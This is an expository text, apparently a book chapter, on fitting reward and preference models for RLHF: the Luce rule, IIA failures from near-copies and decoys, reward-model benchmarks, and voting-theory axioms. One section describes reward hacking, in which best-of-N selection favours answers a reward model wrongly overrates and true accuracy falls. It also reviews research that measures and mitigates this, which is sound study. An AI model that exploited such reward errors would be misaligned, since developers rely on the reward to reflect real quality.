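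Calibration alone isn't enough either. A model that gives every option in every set of four a 25 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, because people pick a quarter of all the options, but it is useless for predicting which option they will pick.

### Predicting pairs from sets of four

Developers can test IIA by fitting scores to choices from sets of four options and then showing a new group of people only A and B. If IIA holds, about 57 percent should pick A. With 400 people the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a result of 45 percent would clearly show that IIA fails.

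The pairs have to be new choices. Pairs split from the original picks all come from people who also saw C and D, so they can't show what people choose when C and D are absent.

Before blaming the Luce rule, a developer should check that the model predicts held-out sets of four well. If it doesn't, bad scores may explain the errors on pairs. If it does, the pattern of the errors helps. For each pair, plot the log of the observed odds against the predicted gap in scores:

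- If the points lie around a straight line with a slope of 1, the Luce rule has passed.
- If they lie around a steeper line, people chose more consistently between two options than among four, perhaps because they read more carefully. With a slope of 1.5, A would beat D 89 percent of the time instead of 80. Strictly, this breaks IIA, but rescaling the scores for pairs repairs the predictions.
- If particular pairs lie well off the line, the other options in the set changed the odds between those two, for instance because one of them was a near-copy. No single set of scores can then fit both kinds of choice.

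Most prompts for a language model get too few picks for such a plot, so developers must pool pairs from many prompts. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out. This is less likely if they sort the pairs by how closely the removed options resembled the remaining ones.

### The order of the losers

A model trained on single picks can be good at predicting which option people pick but still rank the rejected options badly. Their order matters because policy training often scores several answers to a prompt and uses all the scores, not just the highest. Collecting some full rankings would reveal this problem, but it takes less work to remove the option each person picked and ask them to choose again from the remaining three. Random guessing would predict this second choice a third of the time.

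Liu and colleagues also checked whole rankings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that does very well on standard tests, ranked the best report first in 92 of 138 sets of three and got the full order right in 66. When it picked the best report correctly, it therefore ordered the other two correctly 72 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. For sets of four, it picked the best report in 22 of 33 cases and got the full order right in 10 of those 22, or 45 percent, against 17 percent by chance. That is clearly better than guessing, but 33 sets is very few, and the reference rankings came from AI judges. People with or studying for PhDs removed the rankings they thought were wrong.

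Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, argue that tests should reward more than putting the best response first. They collected about seven responses to each of 842 instructions and had people check every response against a list of requirements. One response ranks above another if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. They measured agreement with this order by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. The same Skywork model scored 0.133, the best result among the dedicated reward models, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that compared the responses in pairs, scored 0.513. Given the list of requirements, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. All the responses to an instruction came from one language model, so judges couldn't do well by recognising the work of a stronger model.

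### Benchmarks with one right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known public test in this format. Its 1,865 prompts cover facts, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and nearly all have one correct answer and three wrong ones. The original RewardBench used pairs, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on it went with worse results after policy training. Going from one wrong answer to three lowers the score from random guessing from 50 to 25 percent, which leaves more room to tell models apart. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

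When the benchmark was released in June 2025, the leading models scored about 77 percent overall, with less than 40 percent on precise instructions and less than 70 percent on mathematics. In the paper's later version, the Skywork model leads with 84.1 percent, and the best scores are 66.3 percent on precise instructions and 89.8 percent on mathematics. Wen and colleagues describe the benchmark as approaching saturation.

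RewardBench 2 chooses winning answers by correctness rather than by what somebody picked, because Malik and colleagues wanted to avoid building subjective preferences into the test. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can spot mistakes, but not that it can predict which of four acceptable answers people will like. The remaining 102 prompts come closer to a calibration check. They have several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow", and a model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one by more than the spread among the right answers.

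In *RMGAP*, a successor from May 2026, the right answer depends on what the user wants. Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then write a separate prompt to suit each response. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a model that always scored the same style highest would get 25 percent. The best of the 24 models tested, which included the leader on RewardBench 2, got 49.3 percent. On pairs, the best result was 70.0 percent.

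### From a good score to a good policy

Malik and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. First they used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per question, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. They used a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

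Then they trained a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately with each of 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows 14 of the runs and leaves out three that used deliberately poor reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
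| Same family, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last group had the highest accuracy and selected the best answers, but hardly improved the policy. In the first group, a 19-point difference on the benchmark made no visible difference to the result. Accuracy still matters at the low end, where a reward model that scored 6.1 percent lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's model family, instead of downloading that reward model.

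Other studies have found weaker links. *PRMB* (2026), which tested counselling dialogues, found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.38 between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the trained policies. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a judgment counted as correct only if the model's stated reasons were also sound, but this stricter scoring works only for reward models that write out their reasons.

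### When a higher score means a worse answer

Held-out choices usually come from the same source as the training choices. But optimization favors the answers the model scores highest, and some of those are unlike any that people chose between.

Suppose one answer in 200 has a feature that makes the reward model wrongly score it above every answer without the feature. Only 2 percent of sets of four will contain one of these answers, so top-choice accuracy barely drops. But with 512 candidates, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one has the feature, in which case the reward model will select an answer that has it.

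*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this effect on questions with known answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and an OpenAssistant reward model selected one.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

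Two newer reward models of similar size also improved and then declined on GSM8K. To correct this, Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal state on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they subtract these errors from the score. Accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1 percent on GSM8K and 11.0 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. However, ignoring the reward model's score and selecting the most typical answer gave 80.3 and 22.1 percent, so including the score lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

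According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under some mathematical conditions, true quality in best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. A developer with a trustworthy check of quality can therefore raise N until quality starts to fall. Another approach is to pick the answer at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher probability, so that one overrated candidate doesn't decide the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models with 75 candidate actions and found a modest benefit.

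A reward model can also do worse than chance from the start. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one trained on pairs of image captions in which the human's caption was always preferred to the language model's. The reward model learned to recognise human authorship. It was right only 36 percent of the time on a benchmark where models had written both answers, and the captions it selected from a language model's output mentioned objects missing from the image more often than randomly selected captions did.

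The most direct check for over-optimization is to have people choose between the policy's answers from before and after training. If the preference model's scores predict that people will prefer the new answers 95 percent of the time, but they do so only 60 percent of the time, the model is no longer reliable on the answers the policy now gives. Adding these choices to the preference model's training data corrects its scores on those answers, though training the policy further can expose new errors.

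| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is high on training choices but much lower on held-out ones | The model memorised options, often from repeated passes over them |
| Accuracy is below chance | Reversed labels, or a shortcut that separated winners from losers only in the training data |
| Accuracy is good but the loss is worse than log K | The scores are too far apart |
| The model predicts sets of four well but pairs badly | The Luce rule doesn't hold, or people chose more carefully between two |
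| The model finds the winner but orders the losers badly | The data has too few comparisons between weaker options |
| The benchmark score is high but the policy doesn't improve | The reward model comes from another model family or learned from different prompts |
| Scores keep rising while people like the answers less | Over-optimization |

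## When the other options on the list change the choice

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that runs the same route at the same times. The drivers have no reason to switch, so half of the commuters still drive and the bus passengers split between the two buses. The Luce rule can't produce this result. IIA requires the odds between driving and the red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so the rule predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. Economists call this the red bus and blue bus problem.

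Near-identical chatbot answers can split the picks that one of them would get alone. Suppose people pick answers A and B equally often when they see only those two, and A′ is A with a few words changed. If 1,000 people choose from all three, about 500 will pick B, 250 will pick A and 250 will pick A′. A preference model fitted to these picks gives B twice the strength of A, so it predicts that people who see only A and B will pick B about 67% of the time, when they actually pick it 50% of the time.

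The mistake doesn't show up in the 1,000 picks, because strengths of 2, 1 and 1 reproduce the shares exactly. It appears only when people choose from a different set of options. Splitting each pick into pairs doesn't help, because it records 500 wins for B over A and 250 for A over B, the same two-to-one ratio.

The derivation of the Luce rule assumes that each option has its own independent noise, which is wrong for this case. Someone who likes A will like A′ for the same reasons, so the two answers share most of their noise. If all the noise came from careless reading, with a fresh lapse for each answer, the near-copy would take picks from B and the Luce rule would be right. Real choices probably fall between these two cases.

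A new option takes more picks from the options it resembles than from the others, which psychologists call the similarity effect. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) credits the classic example to the economist Gérard Debreu, who used two recordings of Beethoven as the nearly identical options. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Amos Tversky demonstrated the effect in experiments in the 1970s.

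### Why language models write near-copies

A language model that answers the same prompt four times will often give the same answer in different words. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes such near-copies as a structural feature of generated text. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 percent of the time and a different one otherwise. Then 56 percent of sets of four will contain at least two versions of the common answer and at least one version of the other, a mix that can't occur in a set of two because it takes at least three answers.

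The error favours the kind of answer the model rarely writes. Responses with traditional values were rare in the ordinary samples that Zhang and colleagues studied, so a set that contains one will often have three secular responses as well. If 60 percent of people want a secular reply and split evenly over the three, each gets 20 percent of the picks and the traditional reply gets 40 percent. The Luce rule then gives the traditional reply twice the strength of each secular one, even though most people wanted a secular reply.

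### When the less popular answer gets the higher score

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) worked out in *RLHF and IIA* when this error reverses a preference. They assume that there are two kinds of answer, and that each person wants one kind and picks at random among the answers of that kind. In their simulation, 60 percent of people want the first kind, and the language model writes that kind 80 percent of the time.

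Their condition depends on the choice sets that contain both kinds. The fitted model scores the popular kind lower than the other if the share of people who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the options in those sets. The table shows the results of applying their formula to the simulation's numbers.

| Options per set (K) | Popular kind's share of the options in mixed sets | Which kind scores higher |
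|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | The popular kind |
| 3 | 60% | Neither |
| 4 | 66% | The unpopular kind |
| 5 | 70% | The unpopular kind |

When people choose between two answers, a mixed set has one of each kind, so any majority is enough to give the popular kind the higher score. In mixed sets of four, the popular kind wins 60 percent of the time but fills 66 percent of the places, so a popular answer is less likely to be picked than an unpopular one. A policy trained on enough of these choices ends up writing almost nothing but the unpopular kind, and the same thing happens with DPO. This happens only if the model is already good at writing what most people want. If the developer then collected new choices from the retrained policy, unpopular answers would fill most of the places, and the error would push the scores back toward the popular kind.

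Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting the picks into pairs might be more robust, but in their own setting it fails at the same point as the softmax loss. When all scores are equal, the softmax and pairwise losses change the scores in the same direction, and with only one gap to estimate, that first change determines which kind of answer ends up with the higher score. Showing people two answers at a time does work, because the near-copy is then absent when they choose.

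The researchers also tried this with real text. They used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. It was told to favour a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time, and it picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 percent of cases regardless of how many answers it chose from. The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs with an answer from each system, and another on 800 sets of four with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

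On 1,000 new pairs, the first reward model predicted the pick about 70 percent of the time and the second less than half the time. The second result occurred because the GPT-3.5 answer won 30 percent of the sets of four, while each GPT-4 answer won about 23 percent, so fitting the Luce rule to those picks gave GPT-3.5 the higher score.

This shows that the error persists in a neural network that reads the text, but the researchers built the sets to produce it. With two answers from each system, each GPT-4 answer would have received 35 percent and each GPT-3.5 answer 15 percent, and the fit would have been right. The published result covers only one prompt and uses simulated annotators, though the researchers say other prompts gave similar results.

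Some training methods fail this way even on pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a policy reflect the range of people's preferences, treats the policy's probability of writing a response as that response's strength. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings, and 40 percent prefer one that has 100. To match these choices, the policy must give each wording of the first idea 1.5 times the probability of each wording of the second. The total probabilities of the two ideas are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the policy expresses the more popular idea only 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them. DPO avoids the problem on pairs because it divides each probability by the reference model's.

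### Counting one opinion several times

Near-copies also cast doubt on some of the theory that favours large choice sets. Under the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons between separate pairs in the same ranking are independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this to reduce the number of questions. A developer could show somebody five copies of A and five of B, ask for a ranking of all ten, and get five independent comparisons of A with B. In the paper's proof, the number of questions falls roughly in proportion to K, up to a limit.

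Wang and colleagues warn that this benefit might be an artifact of the model, because a real person is unlikely to rank five copies of the same two items independently. Somebody who prefers A will put all the copies of A on top, so the developer gets one independent comparison instead of five. The guarantee by Lee and colleagues that improves with the number of options also assumes the Plackett-Luce model, so the same caution applies when the options are much alike.

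### Near-copies in pairwise data

Comparing answers two at a time prevents the error in the bus example, but near-copies can still change the scores if people disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the standard pairwise fit with a small penalty on large scores. When every pair is compared equally often, this fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. This resembles the Borda count, a voting rule whose result can change when duplicate candidates are added.

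Suppose people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Romance beats each of the other two 60 percent of the time, and art beats food 70 percent of the time. The table shows how adding two near-copies of the food description to the dataset changes the average win rates.

| Description | One of each kind | Three near-identical food descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 60% | 60% |
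| Art | 55% | 62.5% |
| Food | 35% | 42.5% |

Art moves into first place because it does especially well against food, which now counts three times, even though people still prefer romance to art. The copies would do almost no harm if one set of scores could explain all three comparisons. Here no set can, so the scores are a compromise, and the copies give comparisons with food more weight in it.

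Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data. They represent each answer as a point, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. For three answers at corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer raises that corner's combined weight only from 0.375 to 0.42, so the copy hardly changes the corner's influence. They proved that adding a close enough copy barely changes the weighted scores, provided that people's preferences change smoothly with distance.

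One test of this used descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art had the highest after near-copies were added. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed.

The weights have costs:

- The developer has to choose a measure of distance and decide what counts as the space of all possible answers. In a text embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text), "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" may lie close together, though readers would judge them very differently.
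- Unequal weights make the estimates noisier, since some comparisons count for little.
- The proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, while answers from a language model often appear in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single option.

They also don't know how common harmful near-copies are in practice. Their weights can't fix pairs split from a one-of-many choice. In the opening example, B still beats A twice for each loss, whatever weight that comparison gets. Grouping does help there, because if the developer merges A and A′ before fitting, B and the merged option have 500 picks each.

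### Decoys and compromises

A near-copy of an option takes picks from it, but a slightly worse version can increase that option's share. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen. In that group, 64 percent chose the money and 36 percent chose the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen, and 2 percent did. The nice pen's share was 46 percent in this group, and the money's was 52 percent.

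This is the attraction effect, and the inferior option is the decoy. The effect violates regularity, a condition weaker than IIA. Regularity states that adding an option can't raise the share of any existing option. The bus example violates IIA but satisfies regularity. Every random utility model in which a new option leaves the appeal of the others unchanged also satisfies regularity, because the new option can only take choices away from them. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported a violation of regularity in 1982.

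Later attempts to find the attraction effect have often failed. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with things people could see, taste or recognise, such as fruit, drinks, hotel rooms and films, and none showed the effect. In one, the share choosing a spring water fell from 70 to 52 percent when the researchers added a similar bottle labelled "Duck Fart". The researchers also failed to replicate five earlier experiments that had found the effect with less artificial options.

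Researchers could produce the decoy effect when they described the options with numbers. In one study, 507 people chose between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 percent chance of $507, which is both less likely to pay out than the second gamble and worth less. In a similar study of 791 people, some saw the chances as percentages and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel.

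| Study | Display of the chances | Riskier gamble's share without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| First | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Second | Wheel | 34% | 35% |

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that 11 of 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made it much smaller. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that the effect naturally disappears when people have stronger reasons for their choice or don't notice that the decoy is inferior, and that it often appears when price is one of the attributes. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, later found the effect in choices between gambles, but smaller than earlier work had suggested. *How decoy options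 ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found a similar bias in British wine purchases, though much weaker among people who bought wine often.

Most chatbot answers are more like the fruit and films than the percentages, so attraction effects are probably small in ordinary preference data. They are more likely if labelers see numerical ratings beside each answer, or if the answers compare products by price.

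The compromise effect makes an option more popular when a new option makes it the middle one. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the experimenters added a third, expensive camera, 57 percent chose the mid-priced one. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* found both effects in choices between gambles, though the compromise effect was weaker. A chatbot user who sees a short, a medium and a very long answer may pick the medium one because it is in the middle, and the preference model would then overrate medium answers in general.

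The attraction and compromise effects need different explanations. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) presents a model that ranks the options on each attribute and scores each option by a weighted sum based on those ranks. A decoy improves the target's rank on one attribute, so the model produces an attraction effect. It can't produce a compromise effect, because no single pair of weights makes the middle option beat both extremes.

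### Models that let options interact

The smallest change to the Luce rule is nested logit, which sorts the options into groups whose members share some of their noise. The rule first picks a group and then an option within it. A group's strength is

(Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/λ))^λ

where the sum runs over the group and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the Luce rule. As λ approaches 0, near-copies add nothing to their group's strength. The table puts A and A′ in one group and B in another, with equal scores for all three.

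| λ | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 29% | 41% |
| Near 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Nested logit needs only one extra parameter per group, but the developer has to know the groups in advance, and IIA still holds within each group. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) argues that this is the wrong place to assume it, because attraction and compromise effects arise when people compare similar items closely.

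Probit replaces the Gumbel noise with normal noise and lets any two options share some of it. If the noise of A and A′ has a correlation of 0.9 and all scores are equal, B gets 45 percent of the picks. Probit needs no groups, but for ten fixed options it has up to 44 extra numbers to estimate, and the choice probabilities have no simple formula. For text, a developer could instead tie the correlations to how similar the answers are, which would leave only a few numbers to fit. (Mixed logit, which averages the Luce rule over people with different tastes, can also handle near-copies.)

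Nested logit and probit cannot produce an attraction effect, because both satisfy regularity. Producing one requires scores that change with the choice set. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends the Luce rule by modeling the effect of each option on each of the others. In the pen experiment, the plain pen's presence would raise the nice pen's score by 0.45 relative to the money. In the opening example, A′ would lower A's score by 0.69 relative to B.

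Among ten options, there are 90 effects of one option on another. *DeepHalo* (2026) also includes the joint effects of two or more options, up to the whole set. Estimating every effect separately for ten options would require 5,110 numbers, so *DeepHalo* uses a neural network and lets the developer limit how many options can act together.

These models also need varied choice sets, because context effects can't be detected if everyone sees the same options. In language data, most answers also appear only once, so there is too little data to estimate a separate effect for each. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) avoids this problem by learning how the features of the available options influence the choice, so the model can make predictions about new items.

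A better model of choice doesn't automatically give a better training signal. Training the policy requires one score per answer, but a context model scores the same answer differently depending on the other options. The developer could, for example, score each answer by its predicted chance of being picked over a fixed reference answer when only those two are offered, but somebody has to decide which comparison matters.

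### When the Luce rule is good enough

*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* cites many experiments and datasets in which the Luce rule's assumptions fail. But a rule can fail a statistical test and still predict well, as the Luce rule did for first places in Ragain and Ugander's comparison.

The studies by Frederick and colleagues were designed to find an attraction effect, but they are also a decent test of IIA. The Luce rule predicts that the decoy takes its picks from the other two options in proportion to their shares. The target's share was within about 6 percentage points of that prediction in 16 of the 19 studies. The exceptions were the spring water study, a grape drink study and a popcorn study with only 68 people. However, most decoys got few picks, so these studies provide little evidence about what happens when the added option is as good as the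 original.

Chatbot experiments haven't shown whether the other options on the list change the choice. Tang and Feng compared the Luce rule with the Mallows model, but a reward model ranked their responses by scoring each one separately, so the other options couldn't have influenced the choice.

The Luce rule is easiest to justify when the preference model will be used on the same mix of options it was trained on. Its predictions can then be accurate even if the scores are wrong, as they were for A, A′ and B. Training a policy on the scores is riskier, because the policy will move towards whatever scores highest, including a rare answer that did well only because the popular answers were near-copies and divided the choices between them. A developer can remove most of that risk without a new choice model by replacing near-copies before anyone sees them or merging them before fitting.

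## Pooling choices from people who disagree

The number of options people see can decide whose preference wins, even when there are no near-copies or decoys. Suppose 100 people have firm opinions about three answers and never make a mistake:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

If everyone picks one of the three, A comes first with 40 picks, ahead of B with 35 and C with 25. If they compare the answers two at a time, A loses to both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 75 to 25. The table shows the strengths that fit each kind of data best, scaled to add up to 100.

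| Data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from all three | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| The same picks, split into pairs | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Direct comparisons of each pair | 24 | 51 | 25 |

The fit to the three-way picks puts A first, and the fit to the direct comparisons puts it last, just behind C.

Splitting the picks into pairs doesn't help. It records 40 wins for A over B and 35 for B over A, and leaves out the 25 people who picked C, all of whom would choose B over A if asked directly. Pair-splitting in effect assumes that these 25 would divide between A and B in the same proportions as everyone else. This assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It fails here only when a developer pools the picks, since no individual's preference between two options depends on which others are offered.

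### Plurality and Borda

Ranking options by how many people choose them first is plurality voting, the rule Britain uses to elect members of the House of Commons. Here A wins even though 60 people put it last, because those people split their first choices between B and C.

The fit to direct comparisons instead follows the Borda count, which ranks options by average win rate. B averages 67.5 percent, C 42.5 and A 40. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley-Terry model always gives the Borda order if the data is unlimited, every pair is equally common and each option has its own free score. This is because the best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, as with Han and Xu's split rankings, and the predicted win rate rises with the score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*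 traces this equality to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO also follows the Borda count.

The same argument works for larger choice sets. If a developer shows every set of K options equally often, the Luce fit ranks options by how many sets they win. The table shows how many sets each option wins when one person ranks four options and always picks the best one available.

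| Options per set | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When people choose from larger sets, an answer gets less credit for being someone's second choice. Larger sets therefore favour answers that some people love, while pairs favour answers that most people find acceptable.

Pairwise comparisons don't always produce the result a majority wants. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If everyone picks one colour, blue wins with three votes out of five. But the Bradley-Terry model scores red highest, because red wins seven pairwise comparisons and blue wins six. Red leads because all five people prefer it to green, which is nobody's first choice, while only three prefer blue to green.

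Under both rules, people can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red, blue still has six wins but red drops to four, so blue comes first. In the opening example, the 25 people who like C best can stop A from winning the three-way vote by picking B.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that this changes the rule again, to Copeland, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority vote. Blue then wins, but the training data no longer distinguishes a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

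### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the preference model, such as the chooser's identity or the instructions a labeler received. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

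Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20 percent gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, yet 80 percent of comparisons favor leaving the information out. The comparisons would look the same if the 80 percent lost 10 points and the others gained 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from anonymous comparisons, however many it gets. The fitted order matches the order of average benefits if the hidden context adds noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. That condition is plausible when the noise comes from careless reading, but not when an answer matters enormously to a few people.

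Giving extreme preferences less weight isn't always a fault. As the researchers note, a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested fitted scores against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires an answer to score higher than another if everybody prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow the majority's preferences if those form a consistent ranking. The scores in the colour example violate the second requirement, since majorities rank blue over red and red over green.

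The first requirement holds if each option's score can be set independently. But Ge and colleagues proved that both requirements can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in a reward model where only the last layer is trained. Their proof covers the pairwise logistic loss and the hinge loss.

A simplified case from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens. Suppose one person cares ten times as much about accuracy as about detail. Answer X is one unit more detailed than Y and equally accurate. Answer Z is 0.01 units more accurate than Y and 0.01 units less detailed. The person prefers X to Z and Z to Y. If training limits the overall size of the weights, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because X differs from both other answers mainly in detail. Z then scores below Y, although the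 only person in the data prefers Z to Y.

When choices come from several people who disagree, the weights need no explicit limit. Large weights produce confident predictions, which incur a large loss whenever someone picks a different option, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

Using a more flexible model doesn't always solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also showed that, under further assumptions, weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and all the differences are equally large, though majority consistency can still fail.

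Ge and colleagues' remedy replaces the loss with a ranking method. It gives first place to the answer that wins the most pairwise majority votes, considering only answers that some set of weights could put first. It then fills each later place in the same way, without reversing a unanimous preference. The method requires the majority preference for every pair of answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports another algorithm that violated the two requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real data.

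These proofs show the failures are possible, not that they are common. Ge and colleagues' counterexample depends on tiny differences between near-identical answers. Large groups rarely agree unanimously, so Pareto optimality rarely constrains how their choices are pooled. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

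*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring result, that training satisfies majority consistency if a single person labels each comparison. But the majority answer to each comparison is then presumably just that person's answer, which may differ from what most people would say.

Another approach, the maximal lottery, doesn't use scores. It is a random mix of answers that does at least as well as any other mix in pairwise votes. In the opening example it always gives B, because B beats both other answers. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes all three. Developers can train a policy towards this target, but they need direct comparisons between pairs of answers, which the three-way picks don't provide.

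### Giving each group its own scores

A mixture model keeps the Luce rule but fits separate scores for several groups of people:

P(pick i) = Σ_g α_g × exp(s_gi) / Σⱼ exp(s_gj)

Here α_g is the share of people in group g, and s_gi is that group's score for option i. Each group's choices satisfy IIA, but the population's combined choices may not. Statisticians call this a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. Mixed logit often replaces the groups with a continuous range of tastes. Three groups making up 40, 35 and 25 percent of the population, with widely spaced scores, would reproduce both the three-way picks and the direct comparisons in the opening example.

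We can't identify these groups from the three-way picks alone, because ordinary Luce scores fit those picks perfectly. If the 25 people who like C best preferred A to B, the picks would be the same, but A would beat B by 65 to 35.

Pairs alone aren't enough either. If every pair splits evenly, the population may consist of indifferent people or of two camps with opposite tastes. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved that under the probit model with shared noise, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the pairs equally well, however many a developer collects. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related problem, which is that forced choices hide people who have no preference.

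With three options, combining the two kinds of data solves the problem. Anyone who prefers B to C but doesn't pick B from the full set must have picked A. So:

- A, B, C: 75 choose B over C, minus 35 who pick B from all three, leaves 40.
- B, C, A: 60 choose C over A, minus 25 who pick C, leaves 35.
- C, B, A: 60 choose B over A, minus 35 who pick B, leaves 25.

The other three rankings come out at zero. Each person needs to answer only one question, as long as random samples of the same population answer both kinds of question and the other options don't affect anyone's preferences.

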